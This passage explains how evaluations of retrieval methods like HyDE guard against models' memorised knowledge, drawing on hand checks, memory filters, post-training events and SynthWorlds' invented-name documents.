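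Yoon and colleagues checked their matching procedure by hand on a smaller sample. Two of them read 1,000 generated documents for 500 claims in AVeriTeC, their third benchmark, looking for parts of the gold evidence. They found some in 50.8% of the Query2doc documents and 59.6% of the HyDE ones. The automatic procedure had given 48.1% and 62.3% on the larger set of claims, so GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were about right overall, at least on this benchmark.

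### Programs, new material and invented worlds

A program can check some answers without using a model's judgment, as in τ-bench. This removes errors that the judges share, but not errors in the test material. On FEVER, a program calculated recall from evidence marked by humans, but a model's remembered knowledge could still have raised the score. If a model wrote the answer key, the program will mark answers against any wrong labels in it.

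Removing questions that a model can already answer from memory is a direct way to limit the effect of memory on results. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes this filter for a search task in which the models should rely on documents. For a comparison under seven models, the filter has to remove every question that any of the seven can answer from memory, which may leave few questions. Like any filter that selects questions because models fail them, it also puts those seven at a disadvantage when they are ranked against other models.

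Events that happened after the models' training make safer test questions, because the training data can't include their outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some answers might have been in the training data, so the researchers removed 27% of the questions and repeated the analysis on the 414 that seemed unaffected. The correlation was 0.78.

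New material removed the risk that models would remember the answers, but the models still shared errors. Correlated errors don't necessarily show a shared flaw, though. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake.

New material also stops being new to later models. MuSiQue, a 2021 question set, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text, but *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B scored over 26% in F1 without any text.

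Gu and colleagues propose planting facts instead. Their program takes a network of real facts and produces two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The two versions have the same sentences and the same 161,000 facts, so the correct answers are known in both, but only the real names can help a model remember them. The measure is

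knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Models scored higher with real names even when they could search the documents, so supplying the text reduces the benefit of memory but does not remove it.

An evaluator could use the same design to test HyDE, measuring its gain over plain search in both versions for every model. A gain of 10 points with real names and 2 with invented ones would mean that most of the gain depended on familiar facts. If the gain were 10 points in both, memory of those facts could not be the cause. Because the program is automatic, the evaluator can generate new names whenever the old ones might have entered the training data.

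This check cannot detect one possible bias. A language model wrote the documents in both versions, so HyDE's imagined documents might match them more closely than they would match human writing. That would raise HyDE's gain equally with real and invented names. Detecting this bias would require documents written by people.
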